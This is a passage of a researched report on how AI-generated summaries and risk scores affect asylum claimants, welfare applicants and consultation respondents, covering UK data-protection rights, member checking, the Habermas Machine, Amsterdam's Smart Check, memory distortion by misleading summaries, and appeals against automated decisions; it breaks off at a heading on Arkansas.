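Much of the danger goes away if caseworkers who use the summary also properly consider all the source material. The barristers agree that a decision made this way would not be irrational. But they doubt that caseworkers do so, because a caseworker who still reads everything carefully should save little time. The Home Office counts the 23 minutes saved as a benefit, but caseworkers would otherwise have spent them on the transcript.

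People often read a long document faster once they know roughly what is in it. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and many would already have met the claimant. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said they often or always used an "interview-decide" model, which presumably means that the interviewer also makes the decision. Someone who sat through the interview should notice if the summary has the wrong country or religion. They are less likely to notice that it leaves out something they have also forgotten, and reading the summary might change what they remember.

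A rule that everyone must read 50 pages that a tool has just condensed is a fairly weak safeguard in the working conditions inspectors found. In the same survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritise the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality. Staff were leaving at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. Inspectors also found that caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose.

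A caseworker can also read the transcript without checking the summary against it. Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, says caseworkers have no duty to compare the two. According to Illingworth, the monthly quality check doesn't cover this either.

It is unclear whether the tool even speeds up the system. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. But the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, so there were fewer claims left to decide, and these totals can't show whether ACS helps.

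### What inspectors and judges have looked at

Tuckett's inspectors finished their work in December 2025, before the Home Office rolled out ACS. Only 6 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the question about AI tools had used ACS, so the inspectors' report provides little evidence of how well the summaries work. The inspectors did find that the policy search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability.

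The inspectorate may inspect the summaries. In October 2026, WIRED reported that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering. The UK's data protection regulator was already investigating the Home Office's refusal to disclose how staff use the tools and what training they get.

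In a July 2026 court case, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document, one made up by an AI system, when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED did not say whether ACS or the policy search tool was involved. The error could be challenged because it was in the reasons for the refusal, but a mistake in an ACS summary can influence a caseworker without anyone quoting it.

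### Three data-protection rights

Data protection law may be a more practical route than a fairness claim, because a claimant can use it without going to court. The UK's version of the GDPR, kept after Brexit, gives people the right to see data about them, to have inaccurate data corrected (known as rectification), and to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a supplementary statement.

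Under the Article 15 right of access, an organisation normally has a month to give someone a copy of their personal data. A summary of a claimant's interview is clearly her personal data, so she could ask for "any AI-generated summary of my interview" as soon as the interview ends. But she has to know that such summaries exist, and the Home Office might decide her claim before it replies.

The Home Office can also refuse access if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers could not foresee how this exemption would apply to ACS. It is hard to see how a claimant could undermine immigration control by reading a summary of what she told an official.

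The immigration exemption does not cover Article 16, the right to rectification. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as data that is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". For an interview summary, the relevant fact is what the claimant said. If the summary gives the wrong date for an arrest she described, the transcript is enough to prove the mistake, even if the Home Office does not believe the arrest happened. This makes a summary much easier to correct than a finding that she lied.

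Suppose a claimant told her interviewer that police held her for two days in March 2021 and threatened to kill her brother. The table lists four possible faults in the summary and the likely result if she asked for each to be corrected.

| In the summary | What she can point to | Her chances |
|---|---|---|
| "Police held her for two weeks." | The transcript has two days. | Strong, because this is a factual error |
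| Nothing about her brother | The transcript records the threat. | Fair: she can ask to add a statement, but the Home Office can reply that every summary leaves things out |
| "Her account of the arrest was vague." | She gave a date and a length of time. | Uncertain, because vagueness is partly a matter of opinion |
| "She would face little risk on return." | Evidence about her country | Poor: she would have to contest this in an appeal |

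Since the Home Office hasn't published its instructions to the model, outsiders can't tell whether they invite judgements like the last two.

The right to have incomplete data completed is the best fit for omissions, the fault that the Home Office's sampling is worst at catching. Under Article 16, how complete the data must be depends on its purpose. The Home Office could say that ACS exists to introduce a case, so its summaries need not be complete. That is a reasonable defence of a summary that leaves out a street name, but not of one that leaves out a death threat, because a caseworker can't get to know a claim without knowing what the claimant fears.

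A supplementary statement leaves the faulty summary in place, so it works only if the caseworker reads both. A claimant can already send the Home Office more evidence, but until she sees the summary she doesn't know which point she needs to repeat.

Timing matters even more, because correcting the summary after a refusal does not reverse the refusal. She would have to appeal, and even if she won, the office might not learn from it. Tuckett reports that after a change of computer system the Home Office could not tell its decision-making units how appeals had ended, although it expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

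### Can an opinion be inaccurate?

The EU's Court of Justice distinguished facts from analysis in a similar case, *YS and Others* (2014). People who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal minute that an official had written about each of them. The court ruled that the facts about the applicants in these minutes were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. Applicants could check the facts and have them corrected, but if they disagreed with the analysis, they had to challenge the permit decision. They were entitled to the data in an intelligible form, but not necessarily to the document itself.

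The court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), about a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions about a person count as information relating to that person. This did not entitle him to correct his wrong answers. The court said accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. The data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts or the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

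*Deldits* (2025) applied the same test to a refugee. Hungary's asylum register recorded an Iranian transgender man as female, and the authorities refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court ruled that they had to correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and could not make surgery a condition. The two earlier rulings remained part of UK law when the country left the EU. *Deldits* came later, so UK courts may take account of it but do not have to follow it.

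Together, these cases give a claimant a fairly good chance of seeing and correcting the facts in an ACS summary, which resemble the facts in the Dutch minutes. The sentence about vagueness is her personal data under *Nowak*, so she should be able to see it, but correcting it is harder because she would have to show that it records somebody's opinion wrongly.

When a language model, rather than an examiner, writes "vague", no official has yet formed a view that others can ask about. The UK regulator's guidance says that a record of an opinion should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. A claimant could therefore argue that an unattributed judgement in a summary is misleading as to a fact, because it looks like an official's assessment. The argument is plausible, but none of the three rulings settles it.

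Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that the law should depend less on whether an inference is accurate. They propose a new right covering inferences that could invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable without having to prove it false.

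For asylum summaries, the Home Office would have to show that its tool can reliably judge vagueness in interviews with frightened people who often speak through an interpreter, rather than the claimant having to prove that her account was not vague. A tool whose summaries fail 15% to 22% of checks might not meet that standard. The obvious objection is that officials draw inferences all day and can't justify each one in advance. Restricting the right to high-risk inferences partly answers this, and the Home Office would also only have to justify one tool rather than 70,000 summaries. The proposal is not law, though, and it wouldn't help claimants who don't know the summary exists.

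### Social care and a police statement

Social workers also use AI to write up conversations with people whose support depends on the record. Under the Care Act 2014, a council in England that assesses an adult's needs must give that person a written record of the assessment, a legal duty that asylum caseworkers don't have. So if an AI tool mistakes "can't climb stairs" for "can climb stairs" and the error reaches the assessment, the person has a chance to spot it.

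The duty doesn't cover the notes and transcripts behind the assessment. People can request those under their right of access, but a council may withhold social work records if disclosure would be likely to cause someone serious harm.

It is harder to say how often people use these chances. The Ada Lovelace Institute, based in Britain, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils about AI tools. Staff can describe how they check their own notes, but they can't easily know about mistakes that neither they nor the person in their care noticed. Finding out would require interviews with people who receive care, ideally with their notes in front of them.

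A mistake can be harder to disown when the AI writes in the person's own voice. In one case, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to draft a victim's statement. Anyone who reads such a statement will assume the words are the victim's. If the draft contains a detail the victim never gave, the victim may later seem to have changed their story. Asking the victim to sign the statement is some protection, provided they get enough time to read it and feel able to tell a police officer that it is wrong.

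## Does it help to let people check a synthesis before it is used?

A police officer who asks a victim to sign an AI-drafted statement relies on the victim to notice what is wrong with it. Qualitative researchers have long relied on interviewees in much the same way. In a practice called member checking, they show interviewees an account of what they said so that they can correct it.

### What member checking changes

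Researchers usually let participants check their material, a practice called member checking, after collecting the data and before finishing the analysis. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) describes three common forms: returning a transcript, asking for comments on draft findings, and discussing the findings with participants.

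Sending people a document seems to change little. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, researchers offered 31 women the transcript of their focus group. Seven accepted, and four of them asked for minor changes, such as clarifying a word the transcriber couldn't make out. None of the changes affected the analysis. In *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, 33 older people received a summary after each of three interviews. The only objection came from a woman who felt misinterpreted.

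Talking through the findings with people seems to do more. The same researchers later visited 25 of the older people at home (most of the others had died or were ill). All 25 recognised themselves in the findings, but some added details, and the discussions helped to shape the final theory. For *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, researchers in British Columbia invited six Indigenous participants to work through the analysis with them, using coloured markers and construction paper. They then revised concepts that didn't match the participants' experience and merged overlapping ideas. These studies are small and differ in more than how the researchers asked for feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive.

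Rakowski and colleagues ran a larger check around Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam, where they study the pressures that lead people to break conservation law. They took draft findings to 88 people in 18 sessions. Villagers saw pictures of each pressure, ranked by how often earlier participants had mentioned it, and could reorder the pictures and name any missing pressures. Men and women worked in separate groups so that everyone could speak more openly.

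Of the 88 people, 52 had not taken part in the earlier research. They could judge whether the findings fitted their village, but not whether the researchers had understood somebody else's interview. Village heads recruited participants and the park chose which staff attended, so people with good reason to disagree may have been absent. Rakowski and colleagues, who were assessing their own project, concluded that the check made the findings more credible, but that it was most valuable for dialogue and shared understanding rather than for confirming the truth.

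Some methodologists doubt that letting participants check findings should be standard practice. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* lists the belief that qualitative research requires member checking among ten common misperceptions. Participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that combine many people's answers and leave out names and context. The same problem arises with AI summaries of consultations. Participants may also ask to have their original comments removed or rewritten, and researchers must then reconcile the two versions.

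Whether rewriting is a problem depends on what the record is for. A researcher studying what people thought in March has good reason to keep what they said then. But someone whose housing or safety depends on the record should be able to add what she forgot. An institution can serve both purposes by keeping the original and attaching a dated addition.

### The Habermas Machine

Member checking takes a lot of work, because someone has to read every objection and revise the text. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, gives this work to AI. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

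1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without seeing what the others write.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
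5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine uses the opinions, the winner and the critiques to produce revised statements. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule has to work even when the model writes almost the same sentence several times. Suppose three of five people want to keep evening buses and two want ramps, and the model produces three near-identical sentences about evening buses and one about ramps. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the evening-bus vote could split three ways and ramps would win with two votes. The Schulze method is one rule that avoids this. It compares statements in pairs, so each evening-bus sentence beats the ramp sentence by three votes to two. This stops a majority from losing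 because its vote was split between similar sentences, but it doesn't help the two people who want ramps, so they have to rely on the critiques.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with ones written by human mediators. The researchers had trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators wrote only one draft and never saw any critiques, so we can't use this comparison to judge whether checking helps.

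In three further experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have done so only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This is good evidence that the content of people's critiques improved the statements in their eyes, beyond any effect of being asked to comment.

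The researchers estimated each side's influence by converting the texts into numbers that represent their meaning. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, reports that the original statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the machine tended to give minority views more than their share. But support for the majority position grew during the process, so dissenters could gain influence over the statement and still end up more outnumbered than before.

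Agreement is useful to a group that must settle on one plan, but a council that wants to know what residents think has a problem if its method of summarising changes their minds.

The machine is also designed to produce statements that people approve of, which are not necessarily accurate. Five people may all endorse a statement that avoids the issue they disagree about most. Tessler and colleagues did not find this in small groups, where the statements were informative, but they warn in their 2026 paper that a much larger group might get a short, bland statement.

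### Replications and criticism

Tessler and colleagues repeated the main experiment in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the original findings depended on the kind of people who sign up for online studies. But the same team ran both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

Critics of the Habermas Machine have mostly questioned its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not hold that deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. A blog post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*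 accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine does little for these relationships, since participants never talk to each other.

A more practical objection is that checking a synthesis takes participants' time. According to *Habermolt* (2026), AI reduces the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Probably few of the people who answered Canada's consultation would return for a second round, and those who did might be the ones with the most free time.

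Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest some ways to give participants more control, such as showing them how the reward model predicts they would rank the statements, so that they can correct it. This would matter most for people whose rankings the model predicts poorly, such as those who write in non-standard English. It would also catch errors before they affect which statements anyone sees.

Another suggestion is to work in stages. A thousand residents could divide into 100 online tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement among groups of ten tables, and finally across the whole town. Residents could check the statement from their own table, which is far easier to judge than one about a thousand people.

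The team has not tested this at scale, and it could leave out the concerns of scattered minorities. If the council's 400 respondents sat at 40 tables of ten, the 40 wheelchair users would average one per table. If the machine included critiques made by only one person at a table, ramps might appear in all 40 statements and easily reach the final one. But if it omitted those critiques, ramps would disappear at the first stage, and nobody working only from the tables' statements would know that 40 people had raised them.

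### Opting out, and checking in the room

Greater Cambridge's planning service asks much less of people. It used PlanAI, a tool it developed with the University of Liverpool, to summarise replies to a consultation on its Local Plan, which guides where building can take place. Respondents could opt out of having AI summarise their reply. About 5% did, and planning officers analysed those replies by hand, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from MHCLG, the UK ministry responsible for planning in England. The service's information governance team had recommended the opt-out, partly so that the use of AI would not put people off replying.

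An opt-out gives people notice, because the council has to tell them about the AI before they can refuse it. It also takes little time to provide. In the tool's first trial, analysis by hand took about 18.5 hours, so analysing 5% of a similar workload by hand would take less than an hour.

Opting out doesn't let anybody check the summary, though. The 95% who stayed in had not seen what PlanAI would make of their replies, so their choice is weak evidence that they would have approved of it. In the other pilots, officers had to find the faults. Greenwich's team discovered that PlanAI had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and some early reports left out how many people had raised each issue. Officers can't reliably test the tool on the replies of people who opted out either, since people who distrust AI may also have different views on planning. They would have to read a random sample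 of everyone's replies by hand and compare their results with PlanAI's.

Dembrane, a tool from a Dutch start-up, can produce an analysis of a discussion while the participants are still there to challenge it. They talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones, and the tool transcribes the conversations and identifies themes. The company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years, in cities including Amsterdam and Vienna.

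Those figures, from Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026), show that people use the tool but not that its analysis improves when participants challenge it. The post is favourable and comes from someone outside the company, but it describes the product without testing it. The nearest experimental evidence is the Habermas Machine's critique round, in which people wrote alone and in private. In a meeting, a confident speaker can talk the others out of an objection, and people may let a mistake pass because it is about to end. People who could not attend get no chance to check the analysis. An organiser could measure how much the discussion changes the analysis by saving a copy before and after and counting the differences.

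### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People can't check a risk score against anything they said. Amsterdam asked a representative body to review the whole Smart Check system before the city used it. Smart Check was a model for deciding which applications for welfare benefits needed further investigation. An employee would then follow up on the model's decision. According to the Dutch government's register of algorithms on overheid.nl, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application.

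Most of what follows comes from the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam. At the end of 2021, the developers presented the model to the Participatieraad, an advisory council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. They explained its purpose, the data it used and how they had tested it for bias. The council took time to deliberate and in March 2022 advised the city to stop, for three reasons:

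- The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city accepted criticisms that it could address by changing the model, but it didn't follow the advice to stop. The developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care over personal data. Removing a variable may not remove its effect, however. Even if a model doesn't use someone's year of birth, their age may still affect the result through other facts, such as how long they have lived at an address.

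The city ran a pilot from April to August 2023. Its evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. The evaluators also analyzed the model for bias but could not determine whether it had a discriminatory effect.

Small numbers are a common reason for such a result. If a pilot includes 40 eligible applicants from one group and wrongly flags eight of them, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Evaluators could be confident of a real gap only if another group's rate were very different. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the consultant's blog The Digital Speaker, gives a harsher account, in which the model first unfairly targeted migrants and men and then, after the city corrected for this, Dutch nationals and women. The post is weaker evidence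 than the city's evaluation, but the two are compatible if the gaps were too small or unstable for the evaluators to be sure of them.

In November 2023, the researcher Hans de Zwart advised the city to end the Smart Check project. By February 2023, he had been an informal adviser for almost two years (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). He argued that Smart Check would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The alderman in charge stopped development that November because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

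The Participatieraad's review clearly changed the model, but whether it helped to end the project is much less certain. The city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase and notes that the city council's concerns matched the Participatieraad's. However, 20 months passed between the advice to stop and the decision to do so. During that time, an attempt to rule out discrimination failed and an expert reached a similar conclusion. The city discontinued the Participatieraad in 2024.

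Still, the case shows that a group can judge a model's inputs in advance. The members could see that the model used year of birth and argue that it should not, but they needed results from real applications to know how often it would wrongly flag women or migrants. A review before launch therefore needs a follow-up once there are results, ideally with agreement beforehand on what level of failure would end the project. Amsterdam at least tested its model, whereas the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

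### When a wrong summary changes what people remember

Member checking may miss errors in a summary because it relies on people comparing the summary with their memory, and reading the summary could change that memory.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly. The researchers conclude that an AI system's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to catch them.

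SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the video, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign (the American version of "give way"). After exclusions, there were 328 participants, who returned 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. Of those given an accurate summary, 83.6% answered the question about the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so at least some people were following the summary. Participants still remembered some of the video, as 96.6% knew whether it showed day or night.

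Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants who believed AI had written the summary accepted the false detail about as often as those who thought a person had, and that participants' trust in AI made no difference.

Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 left out the collision. Newer models would probably do better, and Flash-Lite was a light model. The memory result doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because the researchers edited the misleading summaries themselves to swap the signs. It shows how a plausible error affects a reader, whoever makes it. But the experiment tested a false detail and not an omission, even though omissions were the models' most striking fault, so it doesn't show whether people forget a collision because a summary leaves it out.

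The figures allow a rough estimate of what a person's approval is worth. Suppose 1,000 people each check one detail of a summary, and the detail is wrong in 100 cases. If people approve or object at the rates at which participants in the study remembered the sign, the result looks like this:

| | Person approves | Person objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detail is right (900 cases) | 752 | 148 |
| Detail is wrong (100 cases) | 55 | 45 |

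Of the 807 details that people approved, 55 would still be wrong, so the check would reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 7%. Only 45 of the 193 objections would be justified, so an official who accepted them all would introduce more mistakes than they fixed. Without a recording or transcript, nobody could tell which objections were justified.

The real numbers would certainly differ. People will probably remember their own arrest better than a sign in a short animation, and someone whose asylum claim depends on a summary will read it more carefully than a volunteer in a study. But the gap between an interview and a summary can be much longer than two days, and stress does not make dates easier to remember. The estimate mainly shows that people's approval can be fairly weak evidence that a summary is accurate, even when they answer honestly.

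The older people raised only one objection in three rounds of summaries. The summaries may have been excellent, or some people may have adjusted their memories to fit them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

A mistaken approval can also hurt the person who gave it. For example, a claimant might tell her interviewer that police held her in March, but the summary gives the month as May. If she approves it and then says May at a later hearing, her testimony will contradict her original interview, and an official may take that as a sign that she is lying. If she notices the mistake later, the official can point out that she approved the summary. People should still see their summaries, since a caseworker will read the wrong month either way, but officials shouldn't treat a signature as proof that a summary is accurate.

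### Would it help to show the source first?

Everyone in the memory study watched the source video before reading the summary, but that did not protect them a day or two later. If showing people the source helps, it will probably be because they can check the summary against it instead of relying on memory.

Linking a synthesis to its sources is unlikely to be enough to get people to check it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn 2,480 comments about school zoning into 124 composite stories, each with citations to the comments behind it. During four months of public use, only 12% of users interacted with the citations, although many participants in interviews valued them. Most of these readers had little at stake in any one citation. Someone checking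 her own statement might be more diligent, but an institution shouldn't rely on that.

General warnings about AI may not help much either. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews. They were mostly sceptical of the summaries and said they relied more on the reviews. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way. Because people are already sceptical but don't notice the effect, the study suggests prompting them to reflect on how the AI has influenced them.

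The timing of the check may matter too. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns, a forerunner of the new one, in which misleading information impaired people's memory more when they received it just before a test than right after the event. This gives some support to checking summaries on the day, as Dembrane does, rather than posting them weeks later.

An interviewee might check a summary of her interview more carefully if she first reread the transcript, or listened to it in her own language, and wrote down what a decision-maker most needs to know. She would then read the summary, with the relevant passages beside each sentence, and compare it with her list and the transcript. The list should help her notice omissions, which citations can't reveal, and she can use the transcript to settle a dispute about a date. Sim and colleagues did not test this procedure.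 An experiment could plant the same errors in everyone's summaries and compare how many errors people catch with and without these steps.

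## Do appeals correct risk scores and automated assessments?

People who never saw a summary or score before officials used it can often still appeal, which means asking a body that can change the decision to review it. Appeals reverse many bad decisions. But most people who could appeal don't, and those who win usually get their own case corrected without any change to the scoring system.

### How an appeal works, and how a score escapes it

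Suppose an algorithm puts a disabled woman in a lower category of need, and the office that pays for her home care cuts it from 40 hours a week to 25. Procedures vary, but she would typically go through these steps:

1. The office sends her a notice of the cut, with reasons and a deadline for appealing.
2. She asks for a review. Some programmes keep paying for the old hours in the meantime if she asks quickly enough.
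3. An official who didn't make the decision goes through her file, along with anything she adds, such as a letter from her doctor.
4. If that official upholds the cut, she can take it to an independent hearing officer or tribunal.
5. The tribunal confirms the cut, restores some or all of her hours, or tells the office to decide again.
6. If she still loses, she may be able to go to court, though often only to argue that somebody misapplied the law.

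She is appealing the 25 hours, not the category. If the rules tie hours to categories, the hearing officer may only be able to check whether the office gave her the right hours for her category, in which case she loses even if the category is wrong. If she wins, the office may run the same algorithm next year, and she will have to appeal again.

Sometimes there is no decision to appeal. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, selected welfare applications for investigation rather than refusing them. Courts may not be able to help either. Abiri cites work by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on how US agencies' automated tools can leave judges with little or no record to review.

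### Can people contest the score itself?

In the EU, appeals can sometimes correct risk scores, because of a case brought by a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative report on her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the details were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

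Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, the German court reasoned, it would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated (CJEU, 2023). The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit (press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

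The court relied on the German court's description of lenders as drawing "strongly" on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A risk score would probably count too if benefits officers nearly always followed it. A summary that a caseworker reads alongside the transcript probably wouldn't, even if it changed her mind.

Article 22 permits automated decisions based on a contract, the person's consent, or a law that authorises them, but it spells out a right to contest only the first two. For decisions authorised by law, which will include most of those that governments automate, it requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. How far a benefit claimant can contest a score therefore depends a good deal on national law.

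The court's main ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator had rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe what it did well enough for the customer to understand which of his data it used and how. Telling him how different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. The ruling entitles people to a better explanation than OQ got from SCHUFA.

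The European Commission later proposed changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that a compromise draft member states were discussing appeared to have dropped the change.

The UK has already rewritten its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on one of the three grounds, though the limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In an asylum claim, the Home Office would almost certainly argue that a caseworker's reading of the file is meaningful involvement. Like *Deldits*,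 the SCHUFA ruling came too late to bind UK courts.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions, because they don't have to be fully automated. People can demand an explanation of the AI system's role if a decision based on its output significantly affects them in a way they think harms their health, safety or rights. The system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing eligibility for benefits, credit scoring and helping to examine asylum claims, but not summarising public consultations. The article entitles people only to an explanation, so they need another route to get the decision changed.

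It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it appears to apply already. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, and an organisation could argue that it has no "high-risk" system until they take effect. Systems in use before that date may be exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

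Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, which can include a score even if a person signs the decision letter. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it. People will be able to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", according to CFO Dive. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first.

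### Medicare Advantage: few appeal, and most of them win

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many costly treatments. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least in part. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but its figures don't separate refusals by AI from refusals by human reviewers.

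The pattern is more extreme for care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests to enter skilled nursing facilities. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a clinicians' association, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary known for nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care. According to the American Hospital Association, naviHealth refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

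Winning an appeal got these patients their care, sometimes late, but there is little sign that it changed how insurers decide. Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed refusals every year from 2019 to 2024, and the share of requests they refused rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. If insurers were learning from the appeals they lost, they should lose fewer over time. But the mix of treatments may have changed, and the data don't show which treatments insurers refused.

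Automatic outside review may help patients win appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in privately managed Medicaid, for people on low incomes, or in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that insurers review a case more carefully if an outsider may see it next. That is plausible, but the programmes also cover different people and treatments, which could affect the rates too.

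### Arkansas: a lawsuit reached people who never appealed

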